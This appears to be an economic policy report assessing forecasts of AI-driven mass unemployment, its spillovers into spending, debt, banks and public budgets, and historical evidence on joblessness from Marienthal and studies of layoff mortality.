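The economy in the extreme scenario could afford to compensate the losers. Workers receive a much smaller share of a much larger total, so total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its level without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The transfer would be roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, the two largest American programmes for older people. The team notes that no country has ever made transfers on this scale in response to a new technology.

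Compensation would be much harder to pay for if AI replaced many people without raising output much. The team modelled a case that combines the substantial scenario's AI, the extreme scenario's disruption to workers, and an economy that is slow to build new capital. In this case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total labour income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

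The model stops in 2030, largely because it leaves out robotics. Pay for builders and electricians rises by a third only because machines cannot do their jobs and displaced office workers are slow to enter them. The model also omits the fall in spending when people lose their jobs, which can put others out of work, so unemployment could be higher than forecast. It treats workers within each group as identical and assumes that anyone who changes group earns the new group's full wage at once, but people who lose a job and change occupation usually take a large pay cut.

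The absence of robots matters most for the planning case. Of every 100 people in the labour force, about 60 have cognitive jobs, 36 have other jobs and 4 are unemployed. If every cognitive job vanished and none of those workers found other work, unemployment would be about 64 percent. To reach 80 percent, the economy would also have to lose nearly half of its other jobs. Software alone could produce the lower end of the planning range, but only if displaced office workers found no physical jobs. Reaching the upper end would require capable robots, or a fall in spending severe enough to put builders and waiters out of work.

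### A scenario with very few jobs

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, goes much further. The project, an American non-profit, became known for *AI 2027*, a story in which a race to build superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In the follow-up, six researchers describe what they think governments should do instead. Under their Plan A, the United States and China reach a verified agreement in 2029 and hold back superintelligence until 2040. They call the plan a recommendation but present its effects as predictions.

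Even with this slowdown, most people in the scenario stop working. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the scenario's employment rate falls from 52 percent in 2033 to 17 percent in 2038. If that rate is a share of all adults and labor force participation stayed at its current level, unemployment would rise from about 16 percent to about 73 percent over those years, and the country would lose around 19 million jobs a year.

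Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a lower figure in their notes to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project. They write that in the scenario only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, which is about 10 percent of adults if the share is of all Americans, including children. The two accounts may draw on different versions of the scenario, since the project has kept revising it. In both, employment falls at least as far as in the planning case, where 12 to 25 percent of adults are in work.

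In the forecast Hamamoto reports, the American economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032 alone. The share of labour that AI and robots supply, measured by its economic value, rises from about 20 percent that year to about 85 percent in 2035. That share could reach about 85 percent without anyone losing a job, if machines added six hours of work for every hour that people already did. The forecast fall in employment also assumes that machines replace people in their existing work.

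The government in the scenario charges for permits to run computing power and robots, and pays most of the money to American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. The dividend starts at $45,000 a year per person in 2032, reaches about $1 million by 2035, and by 2040 guarantees everyone $10 million, all in 2025 dollars. Adults outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035. The scenario attributes this imbalance to politics and does not present it as fair.

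These payments make the employment figures harder to interpret. Someone with a guaranteed $1 million a year might leave a dull job that still existed, so part of the fall could be voluntary. Seventeen percent employment would then be much less of a problem than if the other 83 percent wanted wages and couldn't get them.

The dividend also depends on extraordinary growth. Paying $1 million to each of about 276 million adults would cost $276 trillion a year, roughly nine times what the American economy produces now. If machines replaced most workers but growth was fast rather than extraordinary, the scenario's job losses could happen without the dividend. Planners should treat the two as separate forecasts, and the dividend looks like the less reliable one.

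The figures describe one possible path, which the scenario's authors think is unlikely. According to Hamamoto, five of them put the chance of something like Plan A at 3 to 15 percent, while Rodriguez and Cox put it at 5 to 20 percent. The authors consider a race to superintelligence more likely. In that case, they mainly fear that people will lose control of AI or that a tiny group will gain control of everything, and they pay less attention to what happens to ordinary jobs.

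Critics have objected to the plan's economics and its form. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, lists over-optimistic economic projections among the ten most common complaints. He considers the projections too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the whole scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin. He attributed this to a difference in basic intuitions between people who think superintelligence would be close to omnipotent and people, like him, who don't. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained that readers can't easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. According to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, other critics dispute how much automated research would speed up progress and how quickly new technology would spread.

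Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the financier Jim Chanos's sarcastic suggestion that the dividend would arrive at about the time SpaceX became worth more than the world's annual output.

Andy Masley, an early reviewer, said he had no idea whether the scenario's assumptions about AI were right, but was surprised by how hard it was to find flaws in what followed from them. That seems a fair way to use the scenario. It shows that a consistent set of assumptions can lead to a society with very few jobs, but it is weak evidence that those assumptions will hold.

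### What company leaders predict, and the evidence so far

Several people who run AI companies have predicted large job losses. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that "whole classes of jobs" would disappear while the world became far richer. Amodei's forecast is more useful because it gives a range and a deadline that can be checked against what happens. The lower end of his range is close to the 11.9 percent unemployment that Anthropic's extreme scenario reaches at about the time he named.

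Both men have a commercial interest in people believing that their products can replace workers, which is a reason to treat their forecasts with caution, but they also see systems before release. Neither predicts unemployment near 60 percent in the public statements that Karger and colleagues cite.

One political forecast comes much closer. In a report, Senator Bernie Sanders's staff feared that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years (cited in Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If 100 million of the 164 million people now in work lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would be about 62 percent. But people have always moved into other work, and the forecast doesn't include an estimate of how many would.

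Tawil identifies three premises behind predictions of this kind: AI will be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions within about a decade, employers will adopt it quickly and lay people off, and there will be too few new jobs to replace those lost. The evidence for these premises is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for AI capability. When researchers introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI agent matched professional work on 2.5 percent of real freelance projects. By November 2026 the best score had reached 41.3 percent. The index leaves out a lot of what employees do, such as dealing with colleagues and remembering what a client wanted last year. Even so, AI agents became able to do a large share of paid, self-contained computer work in thirteen months.

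Most forecasters underestimated this progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts were closer but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but even he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of the year, and it had scored 94 percent by September.

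This record is a good reason to doubt anyone who expects AI itself to improve slowly. It is weaker evidence about employment, because Todd scored forecasts of test results and revenue, and the experts in the survey disagreed mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Those who expected little change in overall employment have been right so far, though the period covered by Amodei's prediction runs to 2030.

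There is less evidence on adoption. The Anthropic team cites census surveys in which 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025. These firms tended to be large, employing 32 percent of workers, and used AI for only a few of their tasks.

Young workers are the group most likely to be affected by AI already. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. In August 2026 they reported that employment of these young workers was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. Pay in the exposed jobs had risen, which would make sense if firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

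The cause is still in dispute. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose work Karger and colleagues also describe, found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a worker's own firm had adopted AI. If AI were replacing beginners directly, the decline should be larger at firms that use it. Hiring in the same occupations may have fallen for another reason, such as weaker demand after the post-pandemic boom, or employers may be hiring less because of what they expect AI to do.

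Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute called mass unemployment from AI "speculative" in Semafor's *Debatable* in April 2026, and expected people to move into other jobs and new industries. He accepted that AI was already suppressing entry-level hiring in some industries, but pointed out that unemployment had not risen in the most exposed occupations. He was right about the data, but they could look the same in the early years of a much larger change. For example, a firm that stops recruiting graduates shrinks without dismissing anyone, and a graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed.

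### The forecasts side by side

The forecasts use different measures, so the table below converts them where possible into the share of adults with a job. If a source gives only an unemployment rate, the conversion assumes labor force participation stays at 61.8 percent.

| Source | What it forecasts or measures | Adults with a job |
|---|---|---|
| Official figures | November 2026 | 59% |
| Anthropic, public survey | 2030, from the median answers of US adults | 59% |
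| Anthropic, extreme scenario | 2030, no probability attached | 54% |
| Amodei | About 2030, 10 to 20% unemployment | 49–56% |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid scenario | 2050, median economist | 52% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid scenario | 2050, bottom of economists' 80% interval | 43% |
| Sanders's office | Mid-2030s, if nobody displaced finds other work | 23% |
| AI Futures Project | 2033, then 2038, if Plan A happens | 52%, then 17% |
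| **Planning case** | **60 to 80% unemployment** | **12–25%** |
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen | August 2026, young workers in exposed jobs 19% below peers | No estimate |
| Remote Labor Index | November 2026, AI matches people on 41.3% of projects | No estimate |
| Todd | October 2026, most forecasters expected too little of AI | No estimate |

The figure for the public comes from a survey of 10,980 American adults in August 2026. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do various tasks and how widely people would use it, and the Anthropic team ran their answers through its model. The typical respondent expected AI to match a skilled professional at six of eight listed tasks by 2030, including running a small online business, yet the answers together imply unemployment of only 4.6 percent. Respondents expected people to use AI for two-fifths of what it could do, and about half of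 that use to involve a worker.

Two sources in the table reach the planning range. Sanders's office reaches it only if no displaced worker finds another job, and the AI Futures Project only if a treaty holds and growth is faster than any country has ever achieved. No source in the table gives a probability for 60 to 80 percent unemployment. The economists' answers imply that it would be very small, but they gave those answers before most of this year's progress in AI and had no precedent to guide them.

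### Why so few people have studied the range

Many economists have thought mass unemployment too unlikely to be worth modelling. ARI (2025), an advocacy group that works on AI policy, observed that many of them shrug when asked about AI and jobs, because new technology has for centuries created more work than it destroyed. That history is a reasonable starting point, and earlier predictions of mass technological unemployment were wrong, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if machines could do nearly everything. The Anthropic team could not estimate precisely how quickly workers displaced by AI would find new jobs, since AI has not yet displaced many, so it had to assume a figure that strongly affects the result.

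People who expect superintelligence soon have mostly worked on dangers other than social and economic harm. *AI 2040* includes the employment rate as one detail in a long story about preventing a catastrophe. It covers how inspectors could find hidden computer chips in much more depth than how a laid-off accountant would pay the mortgage in 2034.

Economic theory also tends to skip the transition years. Neither Korinek and Suh's model nor Restrepo's includes unemployment. The Anthropic model includes it, but stops in 2030 and has no robots. A model of the planning case would need to combine slow-moving wages, difficult job searches, capable robots and falling consumer spending. Some scenarios follow the damage further, such as the fiscal ones by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner and the financial crisis imagined by the research firm Citrini. These scenarios assume job losses and do not estimate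 how likely those losses are.

Forecasters would also have to predict how governments respond, since few would do nothing while unemployment rose from 10 percent to 60. A government might subsidise hiring, restrict automation or pay older workers to retire early, and each would change the figure. If it gave people an income without requiring them to look for work, so many might stop looking that official unemployment never came near 60 percent.

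## How the loss of most jobs would spread through spending, debt and public budgets

If most people lost their jobs, many of those who kept theirs could suffer too. Households without wages buy less and may stop repaying their debts, so shops, banks and governments also lose income. How far the damage spread would depend on what the owners of the machines did with the money they saved on wages, and on how central banks and governments reacted.

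### The size of the shock

No large economy has recorded unemployment of 60 percent. In 1933, the worst year of the Great Depression, about a quarter of American workers had no job.

| | Unemployment rate | People without work |
|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2026 | 4% | 7 million |
| United States, October 2009 | 10% | 15 million |
| United States, April 2020 | 15% | 23 million |
| United States, 1933 | about 25% | 13 million |
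| South Africa, recent years | about 33% | 8 million |
| **Planning case, lower end** | **60%** | **102 million** |
| **Planning case, upper end** | **80%** | **136 million** |

South Africa's unemployment rate is one of the highest in the world, but only about half the lower end of the planning case. The American peak of April 2020 was brief because most of the unemployed were on temporary layoff during the pandemic and soon went back to work. Unemployment stayed high much longer in the Depression, exceeding 14 percent in every year from 1931 to 1940 (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026).

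In 1933, during the Depression, three people still had jobs for every one who was unemployed. At 60 percent unemployment, there would be three unemployed people for every two workers, and at 80 percent there would be four for every worker. Help from relatives, charities and taxpayers with jobs would have to be shared among many more people than it was in the Depression.

### Where the missing wages would go

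Suppose wages make up $60 of every $100 of national income and owners of capital receive the other $40. If 70 percent of jobs disappeared, and those jobs paid the average wage, workers would lose $42 of the $60. For the United States, that would be roughly $13 trillion a year.

If machines produce everything the workers used to, the country still has $100 of income. The $42 that workers used to earn now goes to the owners of the machines, the software and the firms that use them. But owners are usually richer than workers and save a larger share of their income. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 40. Workers then cut their spending by about $38, owners raise theirs by about $17, and firms are left with about $21 of goods that no household buys.

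Someone else could buy them. Firms might build more data centres and factories, or the government might spend more. If that fills the gap, output holds up. If nobody fills it, firms cut production, which lowers incomes and reduces spending again. The fall stops at the level where

output = other spending / (1 − share of income that households spend)

Other spending means investment and government purchases, which start at $30. Households at first spend 70 percent of national income, so that $30 is the remaining 30 percent, and national income is 30 / 0.30, or $100. After the job losses, households spend 49 percent of national income, so $30 is the remaining 51 percent, and national income falls to 30 / 0.51, or about $59.

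| | Before | Output holds | Slump |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $100 | $100 | $59 |
| Wages | $60 | $18 | $11 |
| Income of owners | $40 | $82 | $48 |
| Household spending | $70 | $49 | $29 |
| Investment and government purchases | $30 | $51 | $30 |

In the slump, weak sales destroy jobs beyond those that machines took. If average pay stayed the same, 82 percent of the original jobs would be gone instead of 70 percent. Owners would also do much worse than if output had held steady, so they have a strong interest in preventing a slump, but no single firm can prevent one by keeping its own staff.

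### From lost pay to failing banks

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) describes how a slump of this kind could spread through the financial system. The investment research firm wrote it as a memo dated June 2028 and called it a scenario, not a prediction. By then, American unemployment is 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

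The job losses start with office workers, who in Citrini's figures hold half of all jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending (purchases people can put off or do without). A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and as more displaced workers do the same, existing drivers earn less. Others use their savings to maintain their usual spending for six to nine months, which delays signs of the downturn in official data. People who still have jobs start saving more in case they lose them.

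Weak sales would normally lead firms to invest less, including in AI. In Citrini's scenario, firms buy more AI because it lowers their costs. A company that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

Debt makes the slump worse because repayments stay the same when income falls. A household that takes home $8,000 a month can manage a mortgage payment of $2,400. If its income halves, the payment rises from 30 to 60 percent of take-home pay. Citrini Research stresses that the borrowers in its scenario have excellent credit records, unlike many of those who defaulted in 2008. Their loans were sound when they were made, but lenders had assumed that the borrowers would earn roughly the same income for up to thirty years. In the planning case, the wages lost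 in a single year would be about equal to all American mortgage debt, which totals about $13 trillion.

A bank can fail even if most of its borrowers keep paying. Suppose it has lent $100 in mortgages, $10 of it from its owners and $90 from depositors and other creditors. If a fifth of the loans default and the bank recovers 60 percent of what it is owed on them by selling the houses, it loses $8 and survives. If many banks sell houses at once and prices drop, it may recover only 40 percent. It then loses $12 and can't repay everyone. Banks that fear this lend less, so fewer people can buy houses and prices fall further. In the United States, federally backed bodies such as Fannie Mae guarantee most mortgages, which would protect many banks but pass much of the loss to the government.

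In Citrini's scenario, the first large defaults come from software companies that investment funds had bought with borrowed money. Life insurers had lent some of that money out of ordinary households' savings. When regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital against these loans, the insurers have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. By June 2028, house prices in San Francisco have dropped 11 percent in a year, though a full mortgage crisis has not yet begun.

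In Citrini's scenario, all this happens at 10.2 percent unemployment, a sixth of the lower end of the planning case. The spending and debt figures are Citrini's own, and the scenario is not based on a formal model, so it is better evidence of how the parts of the financial system connect than of how large the losses would be.

### Why economists objected

Shares in several of the companies that Citrini Research named fell after publication, and economists soon replied. Among other things, they criticized the idea of "ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among households. In the scenario, workers' share of national income falls from 56 to 46 percent. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, answers that the share that workers lose goes to owners of capital, who spend some of it and save the rest, and that their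 savings pay for investment. The trading firm Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) adds that total output can't rise while every kind of spending falls, since output equals total spending by definition.

The accounting is correct, but it doesn't rule out a slump, because national income equals total spending at $59 in the example above just as it does at $100. To avoid a slump, investment and government purchases would have to grow enough to keep the total at $100. In February 2026, Citadel Securities put American investment in AI at $650 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. Filling the gap in the example would take an extra 21 percent of GDP, about ten times as much. Firms would also need a reason to invest on that scale, and Albrecht himself relays the point that building AI makes sense only if somebody has the income to buy what it produces.

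In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), Tyler Cowen argues that falling prices would prevent a shortage of demand. AI companies can't earn billions unless somebody buys their output, so prices must fall to a level that most people can afford. Falling prices would also make people's savings worth more, and new products would tempt them to spend. But falling prices hurt people with debts, because a $300,000 mortgage is still $300,000 when wages and house prices have dropped by a fifth. Cowen's argument is therefore more convincing for an economy that has finished adjusting than for the first few years, when many households still owe money they borrowed against their old salaries.

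Citadel Securities also lists what a lasting slump would require: much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of workers, no limit on computing power, few investment opportunities, and no government response. It considers this combination very unlikely. The list is a good argument against Citrini's timetable, but it is much less reassuring about the planning case, which already assumes that AI has replaced most workers and that there was enough computing power to do it. In that case, preventing the slump would depend on investment and government policy.

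Anil Kashyap, an economist quoted in the Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* (2026), thinks large organisations could not change nearly as fast as Citrini Research assumes. The center asked a panel of finance experts whether an AI-driven productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. With answers weighted by confidence, 10 percent agreed, 29 percent disagreed and 61 percent were uncertain.

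In Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, Raghuram Rajan also argues that technology can take decades to replace workers. Automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept working until the 1980s. Rajan is more worried about who profits from AI. If many AI companies compete, their prices stay low, which lets other firms cut their own prices and expand. If a few companies dominate, they can charge high prices and keep most of the gains. Governments would then probably tax or regulate those profits, and Rajan asks how the companies would repay the large debts they are taking on. A financial crisis could therefore begin with AI companies' debts as well as with mortgages.

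There is some historical support for the case in which output holds up but workers still lose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause" of the late 18th and early 19th centuries, when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economy didn't collapse for lack of customers, but for decades most workers gained little from its growth.

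The dispute isn't settled yet, because the recession in Citrini Research's scenario doesn't start until 2027. American unemployment in November 2026 was slightly lower than when Citrini published the scenario, and GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter.

### How much a central bank could do

Many of the critics expect policymakers to step in. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thinks an AI-driven crash is unlikely and that governments would know how to deal with one. Central banks usually respond to a crash by cutting interest rates, which makes borrowing cheaper and encourages firms and households to spend.

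Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model both a slump and a boom. In their economy, workers spend everything they earn, and owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. AI raises the capital share of income from 40 to 43 percent and lets the economy produce 10 percent more. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, owners' total income in the model ends up the same as before. Owners' share has grown, so output must have shrunk:

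new output = 100 × 0.40 / 0.43 = 93

A shift of three percentage points in who receives the income thus turns a possible gain of 10 percent into a loss of 7 percent. If capital's share is 82 percent, as in the earlier example, the same formula gives an output of 49, though Fornaro and Wolf did not design their model for changes that large.

If the central bank instead does whatever it takes to keep everyone employed, the model produces a boom. Investment rises first. Workers' spending initially drops because their share of income falls before the new capital is in place, but later rises above its original level.

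Fornaro and Wolf argue that keeping everyone employed may at first cause inflation. Firms need fewer workers, so they will keep hiring only if real wages fall, and because employers rarely cut pay in dollar terms, that requires prices to rise. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) reports a contrary view from Kevin Warsh, President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. He argued that productivity gains from AI would let the Fed cut rates without risking inflation. Later, Fornaro and Wolf argue, workers may spend so little that keeping everyone employed would take an interest rate below zero, which central banks can't easily deliver.

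The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by about five percentage points in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. It has less room to cut now, because the rate was between 3.75 and 4 percent after its October 2026 meeting, although El Cronista's *The US lost 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) mentions a possible increase in December. The Federal Reserve could also buy bonds, as it did after that crisis.

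Even perfectly managed interest rates would solve only part of the problem in the planning case. Cheap credit could prevent the extra layoffs caused by weak sales, which raised job losses from 70 to 82 percent in the example. It would not lead employers to pay a living wage for work that a machine does for a few dollars. Fornaro and Wolf suggest that governments subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour, but those taxes fund much of government spending.

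### Public budgets that depend on wages

Taxes on work supply something like two-thirds of American federal revenue. Payroll taxes, which fall only on earnings, bring in roughly a third. Individual income tax brings in about half, and around two-thirds of the income households report is pay, so income tax on pay supplies roughly another third.

Owners pay tax on their income too, but usually at a lower rate. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the extra capital income from AI would be taxed at about 15 percent. They use a rate of 10 percent for new investments that earn an ordinary return and 28 percent for existing assets and unusually high profits. The 28 percent combines the 21 percent corporate tax with an effective 9 percent tax on capital gains (1 − 0.79 × 0.91). They average the 10 and 28 percent rates to get 19 percent, then lower it to 15 to allow for tax evasion.

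Suppose the government in the earlier example taxes wages at 25 percent and capital income at 15 percent. It collects $21 from the original $100. If machines replace 70 percent of workers but output stays the same, revenue falls by a fifth, to $16.80. In the slump, it falls below $10.

Government spending would rise at the same time, without any new law. Unemployment insurance in the United States typically pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Average weekly earnings in private firms were $1,307 in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Half of that for 26 weeks is about $17,000 a person. If unemployment reached 60 percent, 95 million more people would be unemployed, and their benefits could cost $1.6 trillion, nearly a third of all federal spending apart from defence and interest, though caps and eligibility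 rules would reduce that. More people would also qualify for food assistance and for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer and would lose it with their job.

Unemployment payments would stop after six months, even if there were no jobs. Lawmakers designed them for people between jobs, and even in the healthy labour market of October 2026, 28 percent of unemployed Americans had been out of work for more than six months. When the payments ended, public budgets would improve but household spending would fall again.

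The federal government can borrow to cover a shortfall, but American states mostly can't, because their rules require nearly balanced operating budgets. A state that relies on income tax would have to raise taxes or lay off teachers and police officers just as private employers were cutting jobs. In Citrini's scenario, federal revenue is 12 percent below earlier projections by early 2028, and investors have begun to doubt the bonds of states that depend on income tax.

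### Four scenarios for federal debt

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI could affect the federal budget over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. They start from official projections in which federal debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Workers lost | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
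| No extra effect from AI | 0 | None | – | 175 |
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 136 |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Owners win and many jobs go for good | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

AI improves the budget in every scenario, mainly because the economy grows faster. In the last scenario, GDP after 30 years is 35 percent higher than it would otherwise be, while job losses build up slowly. Greater inequality also raises tax revenue slightly, because the richest fifth pay a higher average tax rate than everyone else.

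The last scenario has twice as much extra growth as each of the previous two, but debt ends up no lower because all the extra income goes to capital, which is lightly taxed. If the richest fifth received this extra income as a mixture of pay and capital income, debt would be 81 percent of GDP, or 45 percentage points lower.

Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may not happen. In the scenario where everyone gains, debt is 39 points lower than projected, and 30 of those points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices instead of wages. But Congress has tended to let most other spending keep up with GDP, and voters might object if public services and pensions grew more slowly than everyone else's income.

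The results can't simply be scaled up to the planning case. A loss of 6 percent of workers is about 10 million people, while unemployment of 60 percent would put about 95 million more out of work. Dynan and colleagues assume that extra capital replaces the lost labour and that customers buy everything the economy can produce. They note that the last scenario increases the risk of weak demand, because income shifts to people who save a lot, but they do not model that risk. A severe slump would remove the growth that makes their debt figures favourable.

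### Why speed matters as much as size

If a working life lasts about 40 years, roughly one in forty American workers retires each year, or a little over 4 million people. At that rate, employers could in principle cut 95 million jobs in about 22 years without dismissing anyone, if they hired nobody new. To cut them in three years, they would have to eliminate 2.6 million jobs every month, compared with about 800,000 in the worst month of the 2009 recession.

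Debts and budgets also adjust slowly. If the job losses were spread over twenty years, many households would pay off their mortgages in that time, banks could stop offering thirty-year loans to people in vulnerable occupations, and Congress could gradually move taxes from wages to other sources. If the losses came within three years, nearly all the old loans and tax rules would still be in force, and many families would run out of savings before new investment had raised output enough to help them.

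Displaced workers often remain out of work even after employment in their region recovers. Dynan and colleagues describe research on American areas that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Employment there generally returned to its earlier level, but almost entirely because new people entered the local labour market. Few of those who had lost their jobs found work again.

The most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider removes about 340,000 workers a year for 30 years. A rise to 60 percent unemployment in three years would remove them more than 90 times as fast. Spread over 30 years, the same rise would take away about 3.2 million jobs a year, fewer than the number of people who retire each year. At that pace, few people would lose a job they already had, and most of the unemployed would be young people who had never found one. They would have no mortgage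 to default on, but also no savings and, under present rules, no right to unemployment insurance.

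## What joblessness does to health, status and purpose

If a government replaced all lost wages, it would probably prevent many of the early deaths that follow layoffs. It would do less about distress, empty time and lost status, which seem to come partly from not having a job. Nobody has observed a rich society in which most adults have no work but everyone has enough to live on, so the evidence comes from places and groups that only partly resemble one.

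### A village that lost its factory

Marienthal, a village near Vienna, grew up around a textile mill that closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel described how its 1,486 inhabitants were living two years later. In 367 of the 478 families, or 77 percent, nobody had a job. Most of these families lived on unemployment relief of about a quarter of normal wages.

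Ten psychologists spent about 120 working days in the village. They compiled a file on every family, recorded 62 life histories, asked people to write down how they spent a day, and copied figures from the library, the shop and the clubs. They also handed out clothes, ran a free clinic and taught dressmaking, because they didn't want to be mere observers.

The researchers watched from a hidden position at a window as people walked along the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women. Most men no longer carried a watch. On their time sheets, men accounted for whole hours with errands that took five minutes, and one summed up his late morning with "in the meantime midday comes around". Women still had households to run, on far less money. Several said they would gladly go back to the mill, and not only for the pay, even though working there had meant doing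 the housework at night after a day's shift.

People had much more time for reading and politics, but did less of both.

| | Change | Cost or benefit to members |
|---|---|---|
| Library loans, 1929–31 | −49% | Free, after the library dropped its charge |
| *Arbeiterzeitung*, a political newspaper, 1927–30 | −60% | Cheap rate for the unemployed |
| *Kleine Blatt*, a lighter newspaper, 1927–30 | −27% | More than twice that rate |
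| Social Democratic Party, 1927–31 | −33% | Nominal fee |
| Athletic club, 1927–31 | −52% | Nominal fee |
| Choir, 1927–31 | −62% | Nominal fee |
| Cycling club, 1927–31 | No change | Helped with compulsory insurance |
| Cremation society, 1927–31 | +19% | Covered funeral costs |

Cost can't explain most of the declines, though the choir shrank partly because the mill's office staff moved away. The organisations that kept their members offered a financial benefit. Voting barely changed, and officials of every party agreed that political hostility had eased. But personal spite seems to have grown. Villagers reported 9 neighbours for secretly working while on relief in 1928–29 and 28 in 1930–31, and 21 of the later accusations were false.

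Jahoda and colleagues judged that about 70 percent of families were resigned, meaning they kept the household in order but had stopped making plans. Another 23 percent still had hopes and looked for work, and 7 percent were despairing or apathetic. These figures rest partly on the team's impressions, and Lazarsfeld later admitted that their sampling was probably never very good. In *An unemployed village* (1932), Lazarsfeld explained the resignation as a kind of protection. People wanted less as their incomes fell, so they didn't feel the full pressure, but he expected them to collapse if incomes fell much further.

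The main reason these findings might not apply to people whose lost income is replaced is that the families studied were poor. On the day before a relief payment, 19 of 38 schoolchildren had only dry bread or nothing for their packed lunch. Hunger and worry can make it hard to read, even when there is a free library. Attitudes also followed income closely, with hopeful families averaging 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent and apathetic ones averaging 19.

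The village had also recovered a little from the first shock. The theatre club staged four productions in 1929 and ten in 1930, and the wrestling and football clubs re-formed after breaking up. The team never met some of the most energetic villagers, because sixty people, mostly under forty, had already emigrated.

Clavey (2019) places the Marienthal study within Marxist debates in interwar Austria about the future of the working class. Many Marxists at the time expected mass unemployment to lead to revolt, which if anything makes the study's finding that the unemployed became resigned more credible. Marienthal is good evidence that people who lose their work and most of their income together may withdraw from public life, but it can't show how they would behave if they kept the income.

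### How much of the harm comes from lost pay

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce had shrunk by at least 30 percent from its peak. Mass layoffs depend on the firm's fortunes rather than one worker's health, so these men are unlikely to have lost their jobs because they were already ill. The study matched pay records with death records up to 2006 and compared the displaced men with similar men who had not been displaced.

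In the year after a layoff, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later they were still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier. The absolute risk was small. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 in every 1,000 laid-off men died each year, compared with 3.7 in every 1,000 other men.

The displaced men's long-run earnings were 15 to 20 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Across the whole sample, earnings that were 1 percent lower went with a death rate about 0.5 percent higher. Lower pay alone would therefore predict a rise in the death rate of

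0.15 to 0.20 × 0.5 = 7.5 to 10 percent

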